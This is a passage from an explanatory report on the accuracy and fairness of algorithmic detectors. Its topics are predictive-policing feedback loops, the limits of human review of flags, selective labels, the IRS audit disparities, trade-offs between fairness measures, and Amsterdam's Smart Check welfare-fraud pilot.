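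A simplified version shows how a small difference grows. Suppose the police start with equal patrols in A and B, then divide them each month according to the previous month's records. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every month, so B gets 52% of the patrols after one month, 72% after ten and 92% after 25.

Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas. If police went to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, they would discard 90% of the records of crimes they discovered in A and 10% of those in B. In simulations, this brought the patrols back to roughly the right split.

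### When the loop does not arise

The feedback loop is weaker where residents report most crimes themselves, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the model by Ensign and colleagues, such reports reduced the distortion but did not remove it. There is no loop if nobody follows the predictions, which police say happened in Plainfield. Patrols may even lower an area's recorded crime if they deter more crime than they uncover.

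Crime records can be biased even without a feedback loop. Victims in some districts are less likely to report crimes, so software trained on their reports will send those districts too few patrols. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) report in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that a study of Bogotá found this effect in simulated data.

Abandoning the software may not end the feedback loop, because human analysts use the same records. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, which began using predictive models around 2018. Traditional hot-spot policing, in which officers go where past crimes were most common, also produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster and might have become worse over a longer period. In some simulations the bias sent too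 many patrols to white neighbourhoods, so which neighbourhoods are over-policed depends on the city and its records.

Chicago's first list had some of the conditions for a feedback loop, in which police attention to listed people raises their later scores. Officers were about 50% more likely to report a contact with someone on the list than with a similar person off it, and they arrested more of the listed people for shootings. Later versions of the list used arrests to calculate scores. But the first list did not significantly increase arrests overall, and Saunders and colleagues did not test whether the extra attention raised anyone's later score.

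### Predicting serious violence in Britain

British officials have tried to predict even rarer events. West Midlands Police led work on a Home Office-funded tool to identify people who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers first put its accuracy at up to 75%, but Wired reported in 2020 that this fell below 20% after they corrected a coding error. The police had not yet used the tool.

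The Ministry of Justice later studied whether official records could help predict who would kill. In April 2025 Statewatch published documents about the study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry said the project was only research, used data about people with convictions, and was meant to improve risk assessments of people on probation. Statewatch said the police had also agreed to share data about people without convictions, including victims of domestic abuse.

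Homicide is so rare that even a good model would flag mostly people who would not go on to kill. Suppose that 500 of 500,000 people in such records will kill someone in the next year, the same base rate as in the running example. In the Heller study, the top 500 contained 2.9% of the victims in the sample and 0.13% of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 23. A homicide model with the same ratio would have a precision of about 2%. A probation officer could reasonably use its flags to decide whom to offer extra support, but the flags could not justify sending people back to prison, because about 98 of every 100 people flagged would not kill anyone that year.

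## Can human reviewers catch the false alarms?

Operators whose detectors flag many innocent people often reply that a person checks every flag before anyone acts. Suppose a reviewer checks the 10,790 people on the running example's loose list, confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 720 true cases and about 500 innocent people, so precision rises from 7.4% to 59%.

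The reviewer's likelihood ratio is 90% ÷ 5%, or 18, which raises the odds that a flagged person is a true case from 800:9,990 to 14,400:9,990. Together, the detector and the reviewer find 72% of true cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The tight threshold has the same false-alarm rate but finds only 50% of true cases. A loose threshold followed by a good review can therefore be better than a tight threshold alone, though it requires 10,790 reviews.

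### When the reviewer repeats the detector's mistakes

This result depends heavily on the 5%, which has to be the reviewer's error rate among innocent people whom the detector has already flagged:

odds after review = odds after a flag × (share of flagged true cases confirmed ÷ share of false alarms confirmed)

A reviewer who would clear 95% of innocent people picked at random may clear a much smaller share of the innocent people the detector flags, because it selects those who look guilty. The 5% error rate applies to flagged people only if the two checks are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. An officer who compares Shaun Thompson's face with his brother's photograph relies on the same likeness that misled the software, whereas a bank card in Thompson's name is evidence that doesn't depend on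 his face.

In the third row below, 30% of the false alarms look so suspicious that the reviewer confirms half of them.

| Review of the loose list | True cases confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Independent of the detector | 720 | 500 | 59% |
| Partly misled by the same evidence | 720 | 1,850 | 28% |
| Confirms 90% of everyone | 720 | 8,990 | 7.4% |

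The reviewer in the last row shortens the list without making it more accurate. A reviewer who sees only the scores could make it more accurate by confirming just the highest, but the operator could get the same result by raising the threshold. A reviewer can add more only with information or judgement that the detector lacks, such as the payroll records in HMRC's employment check.

### When true cases are rare

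People also judge cases differently when nearly all of them are innocent. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 1 picture in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read just those 100 mammograms in one sitting, so that half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. They wrongly flagged 20% of the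 healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the second reading, a difference that could be due to chance. The two readings differed in more than the cancer rate, since the radiologists knew that the second was a study.

Airport security staff were likewise better at finding weapons in bag X-rays when weapons were more common, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

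The cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people demand before answering "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "no", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate.

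For someone reviewing flags, this shift means missing more true cases but also clearing more innocent people. If the radiologists' error rates applied to the loose list, a reviewer with the clinic's rates would confirm 560 true cases and 1,998 false alarms, while a reviewer with the laboratory's rates would confirm 704 true cases and 2,697 false alarms. Precision would be about the same, at 22% and 21%. The reviewer with the clinic's rates would clear about 5 more innocent people for each extra true case missed, which is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm.

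Caruso and colleagues found the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, people classifying ambiguous items can shift the opposite way and begin to count milder examples as the clear ones become rarer. A fraud investigator who seldom sees real fraud and never learns how cases turn out might start to treat untidy paperwork as suspicious. But nearly all this research concerns pictures, so it is uncertain which way someone reading a benefits file would shift.

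The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. But some misses are hasty answers, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people catch many of them if they can go back and correct themselves. Operators could at least let reviewers change their answers. They could also mix known cases into the queue, as Evans and colleagues did, to find out how many their reviewers miss.

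### Automation bias

Reviewers start out knowing that a machine has flagged the person as suspicious. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such output and discount evidence against it, makes them more likely to confirm false alarms, whereas the rarity of real cases usually makes them more likely to clear people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this with a military task in *What is Human in Judgment?* They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

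On the easier pictures, where participants could see every feature they needed, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the rounds in which it was wrong, compared with about 18% for the public. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. The cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

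The result is encouraging for military training, but the comparison is imperfect. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance, so many members of the public had some reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but the number of rounds suggests that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer. The cadets were also under no pressure from a commander to find more targets.

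In face matching, human reviewers can make the final decisions less accurate than the system's own. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing the verdict of a simulated recognition system. People did better than they did without the system, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct verdicts and often accepted its mistakes, even on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly unaided.

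Police reviewers in London had mixed success with real faces. Pete Fussey and the legal scholar Daragh Murray observed six of the Met's early trials of live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. The software produced 42 matches. Officers dismissed 16 and tried to stop the other 26 people, but four disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Excluding the four who got away, and assuming all 16 dismissed matches were wrong, the officers caught about half of the false alarms and raised precision from 21% to 36%. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", which Computer Weekly calls a form of automation bias. The Met's current software produces far fewer false alarms, which may give officers better reason to trust it but could also make them less likely to notice a mistake.

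Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

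### Alert fatigue

Even conscientious experts may stop paying attention if they see too many alerts, especially if most are false. This is called alert fatigue. The best evidence for it comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about possible problems with treatment. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. The clinicians may have been right to ignore some reminders, but someone who ignores them out of habit will also ignore the important ones.

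A tired reviewer of flags will probably do whatever takes the least effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. If an agency's software lets staff confirm a flag with one click but requires a written explanation to clear someone, fatigue will cause more innocent people to face action. Fatigue will lead to more missed cases if clearing is the easier option.

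Reviewers can also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An operator therefore can't assume that reviewers who overrule 10% of flags are overruling the least accurate 10%.

### When review works

The clearest success comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of being taken into foster care within two years.

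Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that with it they did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

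These social workers had several advantages over an officer approving a list of names. They could read the new allegation, which the algorithm had not used, and discuss it with colleagues. They could ignore the score, and they could investigate a child with a low one. They also knew what information the score was based on. The trial doesn't show which advantage mattered most, because every team had all of them.

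*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites research in which child protection staff tended to override risk scores that the software had calculated wrongly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. But not everyone uses discretion well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, but also that race predicts when judges depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

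### Does requiring review excuse bad detectors?

Many laws and policies require a person to check an algorithm's output, as EU law does for automated alerts about air passengers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a detector it could not otherwise defend by promising that a human will make the final decision. If an innocent person is then harmed, the agency can blame the employee who approved the flag, even though others chose the detector, the threshold and the workload. The Home Office cited human review when it defended the biased police database search, but inspectors later found that some investigators did not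 know how to treat a match.

Defenders of review can reply that a well-resourced check removes many errors and even a mediocre one helps. In the running example, a reviewer who caught only half of the false alarms would spare about 5,000 people. The disagreement depends largely on what the agency would do if it couldn't promise a review. If it would act on the loose list anyway, the independent reviewer spares 9,490 innocent people. If it would abandon the detector, promising a review exposes 500 innocent people to harm but also finds 720 true cases.

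Green proposes that agencies, before adopting an algorithm, should have to show evidence that their reviewers can do the job. Someone who believes that review works when it is well resourced has little reason to object, since the evidence would show whether the resources are sufficient.

### How many reviewers does a threshold need?

Human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", Green says in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. An operator can calculate how tight the schedule will be before choosing a threshold:

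reviewers needed = flags per day × minutes per check ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

Suppose reviewers have to clear the running example's list in a month of 20 working days, a real check takes 30 minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on checks. The tight list produces 50 flags a day and needs five reviewers, while the loose list produces about 540 and needs 45. If the operator lowers the threshold without hiring anyone, the five reviewers have about three minutes for each person.

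Suppose also that a reviewer with three minutes per case still confirms 90% of true cases, but confirms half of the false alarms because there is no time to look for evidence of innocence.

| Threshold and time per check | Reviewers | True cases confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, 30 minutes | 5 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| Loose, 30 minutes | 45 | 720 | 500 | 59% |
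| Loose, 3 minutes | 5 | 720 | 5,000 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold finds 270 more true cases in either row. Each extra true case comes with about 1.8 more false alarms if there are 45 reviewers, and about 18 if there are five. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the loose threshold could be right for the larger team, depending on what the extra staff cost, but it is wrong for the smaller one. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold and the amount of review together. A manager who demands more names from the same staff also lowers the quality of each check.

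More time does not guarantee better judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes the bias worse. Extra minutes probably help most when reviewers use them to find new evidence, such as by phoning an employer or asking the person for an explanation. An Israeli officer described reviews that took 20 seconds per name, though Kahn and colleagues think this was probably not how the army used Lavender. At that rate, one reviewer could approve 1,080 people in a six-hour day, but could check only 12 if each took half an hour.

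## How can errors be measured, for everyone and for each group?

Reviewers can clear people whom a detector has wrongly flagged, but they never see most of the people it has missed, because an agency learns the truth only about the people it investigates. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so it has no outcomes for the people judges detained.

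In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing the same problem in graduate school while helping a lender test software. Repayment records showed who was right when the software turned down a borrower whom a loan officer had accepted, but when the software accepted someone the officer had turned down, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check.

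Selective labels can make a good new detector look bad. Suppose it flags 1,000 people, 600 of them true cases, but investigators have so far caught only 200 of the 600. If the agency treats the other 800 as innocent, it will measure a precision of 20% when the true figure is 60%. A model trained on the same records will learn to find the sort of people investigators already suspected, which can start a feedback loop like the one in policing.

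Analysts can try to correct the records by giving more weight to investigated people who resemble the uninvestigated ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail, even if the records contain everything the investigators knew. If investigators never look into a certain type of person, the analyst has nobody of that type to weight. Correction is even harder if officials relied on something they did not record, such as a defendant's manner in court. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results.

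### How to find the misses

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the people the detector did not flag. In the running example, an agency using the tight threshold could check 1,000 of the 9,790 people who score between the tight and loose thresholds. It would find about 31 true cases, which would put the marginal precision of loosening the threshold between roughly 2% and 4%. That estimate is accurate enough to decide whether to loosen the threshold if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, but not if a miss is as bad as 32.

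An agency learns much less from random checks of people with very low scores. Below the loose threshold there are 200 true cases among 989,210 people, so a random check of 1,000 would most likely find none. Finding none would be consistent with any number of misses up to about 3,000. For a trait this rare, the agency should concentrate its checks just below the threshold and accept that it can't count the remaining misses precisely.

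An agency can also compare two detectors without knowing how many true cases there are. It randomly divides claimants into two equal groups, uses the old detector on one and the new detector on the other, and investigates 500 people in each. The groups should contain about the same number of fraudsters. If the old detector finds 150 and the new one finds 200, the new one has missed about 50 fewer, whatever the total. D'Amour explains a general version of this result, which Ben-Michael and colleagues proved for officials working with and without advice from software. A trial comparing those officials can't show exactly how the software would perform alone, because the software might flag people whom no official investigated.

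Once a detector is in use, the agency should record each investigation's result beside the person's score, so it can track marginal precision as well as overall precision.

### What random tax audits revealed

Errors on tax returns are common enough for random checks of a whole population to work well. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines a random sample of returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) combined nearly 72,000 of these random audits with records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits.

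The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Because these estimates are imperfect, the researchers calculated a range for the difference in audit rates. For 2014 returns, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The difference was concentrated among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes, even though software chose most of those audits without using race.

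Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but this does not fully explain their higher audit rate. Elzayn and colleagues still found higher audit rates for Black claimants when they compared people who had underreported similar amounts. The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing about 1.45% of claimants for audit, close to the share actually audited.

| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
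|---|---|---|
| Its actual method | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. The people who underreport the most are disproportionately not Black. Many of them have business income and hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that marriage rates contribute, because someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child.

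Even a detector with perfect information about overclaims would therefore select Black claimants for audit more often, though the gap would be smaller than it was in the IRS's audits. Prediction errors may explain some of the remaining gap. The IRS used birth records to check family relationships, and records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's details.

Pursuing all unpaid tax would cost more per audit. A return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 to audit, compared with $23 for other returns claiming the credit. In the simulation, switching to this target raised the share of audits that went to business returns from 3% to 93%, which adds about $310 to the average cost of an audit. But the average audit chosen by prediction would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax. The IRS may not collect all of that money, but the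 difference is large enough that focusing on credits is hard to defend on cost alone.

### What the IRS changed

The IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in September 2023 that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised fewer postal audits of credits, changed how its scoring used information about where children live, and planned to pilot two new selection methods. It also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents. This helped more with mothers than with fathers.

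The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog, checked its progress in the report *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS division responsible for most of these audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607. Fewer innocent people would have faced an audit, but cutting the number doesn't by itself change the ratio between groups. If the IRS audits half as many people from each group, Black claimants are still about three times as likely to be audited.

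By May 2025 the IRS had no results to report from its new scoring model or its pilots. It had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, although it agreed to define one and to monitor audits by group every year. It has since lost many of the staff it had hoped to move to audits of wealthier taxpayers. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that audits of partnerships, which many wealthy people use, fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025. The agency's chief executive says technology is helping it target audits more efficiently.

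### How much can a small test prove?

The IRS could learn so much partly because it had tens of thousands of random audits. A smaller sample leaves a wider range of plausible answers, which statisticians express as a confidence interval. For a reasonably large random sample, a 95% interval extends above and below the measured rate by about

1.96 × √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people checked]

If investigators check 300 flagged people and find that 90% are true cases, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true precision is probably between 86.6% and 93.4%. Narrowing the margin to one point would require checking about 3,500 people. A group that makes up 30 of the 300 has a margin of about 11 points, so a sample that is large enough for the whole list can be too small to give a useful estimate for a minority group.

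The NSA's test of SKYNET had only seven true cases, all couriers. That is too few for the formula, but an exact calculation still works. If a detector with a fixed threshold catches four of seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Even if it catches all seven, the rate could be as low as 59%. SKYNET's best false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it rests on only eight false alarms among 100,000 phones. The interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.016%, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms among 55 million phones.

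These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for mistakes by the people who label cases as true or false, or for differences between the sample and the population on which the operator will use the detector.

### When the population changes

A detector tested on a large sample can still become inaccurate as the population changes, a problem engineers call drift. This can happen within a single tax season. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) wrote in a letter published by the US Treasury that people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit early differ greatly from those who claim it late. The IRS used to select a fixed number of cases from this changing population. It now adjusts its selection to find the most productive cases.

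People also change their behaviour once they know what a detector flags. Elzayn and colleagues had access to details of the IRS's selection methods but could not publish any that would help taxpayers manipulate their audit risk. Secrecy slows this adaptation but also makes the detector harder for outsiders to check.

An operator who checks only flagged people can't tell whether the detector is failing or fraud is becoming less common. Suppose half of the true cases whom the loose threshold used to catch learn to avoid it. Correct flags fall from 800 to 400, and precision falls from 7.4% to about 3.8%. The same would happen if half of all true cases stopped committing fraud. The operator can distinguish the two explanations only by also checking unflagged people.

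Those checks have to be repeated. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS based its projections for 2022 partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, adjusted for later filing patterns. An update due in autumn 2025 was delayed, which makes it harder to tell whether people have become less honest since the agency lost so many auditors.

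### Why one threshold can produce unequal errors

An operator who measures errors by group will often find that innocent people in one group face more false alarms than innocent people in another. This can happen even if a flag is equally reliable in both. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), using an equation that can be written as

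false-alarm rate = detection rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100,000 people, with 2,000 true cases in A and 1,000 in B. In both groups, a detector finds 60% of the true cases, and half of the people it flags are true cases. It wrongly flags 1,200 people in A and 600 in B. An innocent person's risk of a false alarm is therefore about 1.2% in A and 0.6% in B, although precision and the detection rate are the same. An imperfect detector can't equalise all three measures when base rates differ.

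Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. A given COMPAS score meant roughly the same risk of recorded reoffending for Black and white defendants, so the two groups' error rates had to differ. A later version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that Black defendants had a higher false-alarm rate even among people with few previous offences, so longer criminal records don't fully explain the gap.

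### Why hit rates can mislead

Investigators often look for bias by comparing each group's precision, the share of flags that are right, which they call the hit rate. A lower hit rate in one group doesn't necessarily mean that officials are acting on weaker evidence against its members.

Hit rates can differ between groups even when officials apply the same threshold to both. Suppose officials search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. In group A, half of the people they search have an 80% chance and half have a 12% chance, so the hit rate is 46%. In group B, only a tenth have an 80% chance and the rest have a 12% chance, so the hit rate is about 19%. Hit rates can also match when the thresholds differ. If officials required a 40% chance in group B, and everyone they searched there had a 46% chance, the two hit rates would be equal, and comparing them would not reveal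 that officials searched people in group A on weaker evidence.

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel developed the threshold test to deal with this. It uses each group's search rate and hit rate to jointly estimate how risk is distributed within the group and how much suspicion officers require before a search. They applied it to traffic stops in North Carolina and found that officers generally searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. The test relies on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions. An agency whose software records scores can compare groups more directly by investigating people who score just above the threshold and checking whether marginal precision is the same for each group.

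### One threshold or several?

The argument for using one threshold is that officials should demand the same evidence against everyone. To equalise false-alarm rates in the example above, the operator would have to raise the threshold for group A, lower it for group B, or both. Someone in group B could then be investigated on evidence that would not be enough to investigate someone in group A.

Equal false-alarm rates can also be poor evidence of fair treatment. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives an example in which the rates for Black and white people become equal only when the predictions for Black people are barely better than random. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against using these rates to measure fairness, notes that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. Anyone who wants different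 thresholds for racial groups should therefore explain whether men and women should have different thresholds too.

Supporters of different thresholds object that an innocent person in group A faces twice the risk of a false alarm because of what other members of the group have done. This objection is strongest when a false alarm means detention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-alarm rates matter most in that case, while equal miss rates may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) asks whether a false positive also harms Black people differently. If it harms them more, the cost rule supports a higher threshold for them, though an agency could often measure the hardship directly, such as the loss of a refund needed for rent, without using race as a stand-in.

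If the records are biased, a single score threshold may hold two groups to different standards of evidence. Suppose true fraud rates are equal, but investigators discover 80% of the frauds in group A and 40% of those in group B. A model trained on the results will underestimate the risk in both groups, but by more in B. If the agency flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least 3%, the real risk at the threshold is 3.75% in A and 7.5% in B. Setting a different threshold for each group would correct this, but if the recorded difference in fraud rates were real, it would instead hold the groups to different standards.

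Random audits can help an agency check whether a difference between groups is real. If they confirm the difference, the argument for one threshold is strong. But audits can't settle whether injustice caused the difference. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, for example, points to housing and policing policies that have contributed to higher arrest rates for Black people. Audits also can't show whether the rule being enforced is fair, as with the tax rules about unmarried partners' children.

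### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to solve these problems before using a fraud detector. After the Dutch childcare scandal, the city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a larger share of incorrect applications. More than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. During an investigation, investigators could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

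The city trained its model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and limited it to 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, sets out three human checks. One employee would decide whether a flag deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff also received training to counter automation bias.

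The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs. In March 2022 it still called for the experiment to end, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam officials decided that the same share of applicants in each group should be wrongly flagged. That share is a fraction of everyone in the group, whereas the false-alarm rate is a fraction of only the people with nothing to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the first model's results on several measures.

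| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but its flags against them were correct more often. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the test deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. City staff made those judgements, so the difference could reflect the applicants, the staff or both.

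The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. To correct this, the data scientists changed the weights in the training data. They gave less weight to applications from non-Western nationals that had deserved investigation and more weight to those that had not, and did the opposite for Western nationals. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false-alarm rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

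In spring and summer 2023, the city used the reweighted Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers normally did and was hardly any better at choosing them. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Smart Check flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If scores were accurate for a population in which half the cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of only about 9% in a population where 7% did. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

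The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If there were 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 18 more mistakes, which is well within normal variation. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Accounts of the pilot also differ on whether it had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process. Both could be right if staff checked applications only after seeing the model's result, but then their checks would not show whom they would have chosen without it.

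The project's manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because a detector that causes more investigations without choosing people better has little value, whatever its bias. But the decision returned applicants to caseworkers who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. By June 2025, Amsterdam had postponed its promised report on bias in the caseworkers' decisions several times.

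## How sure does the law require officials to be?

The law limits officials' freedom to decide how much evidence they need before acting on a flag. In criminal cases, it requires stronger evidence for more severe actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) describes the American standards. A police officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly or pat down their clothes for a weapon, and "probable cause" to search or arrest them. A jury needs proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" to convict.

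Courts define these standards in words. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a survey that asked 124 American judges, most from state trial courts, to express each standard as a percentage. The standard deviation shows how far the answers typically were from the average.

| Standard | Example of its use | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief stop, pat-down | 42% | 22.5 points |
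| Probable cause | Search, arrest | 50% | 16.6 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% | 5.4 points |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73% | 10.6 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 points |

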